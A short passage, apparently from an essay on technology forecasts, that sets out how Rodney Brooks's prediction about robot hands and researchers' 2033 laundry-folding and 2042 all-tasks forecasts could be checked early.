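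Two of these forecasts can be checked early. Brooks's claim about hands in practical use runs to the start of 2036, and the researchers' date for laundry is no later than 2033. If a robot can fold a mixed basket of clothes as fast as a shop employee by then, in a place it has never seen, Brooks's pessimism about hands will be hard to defend. If robots are still several times slower than people in 2033, the laundry forecast will have slipped for a second time, and the 2042 date for every task will look far too early for physical work.
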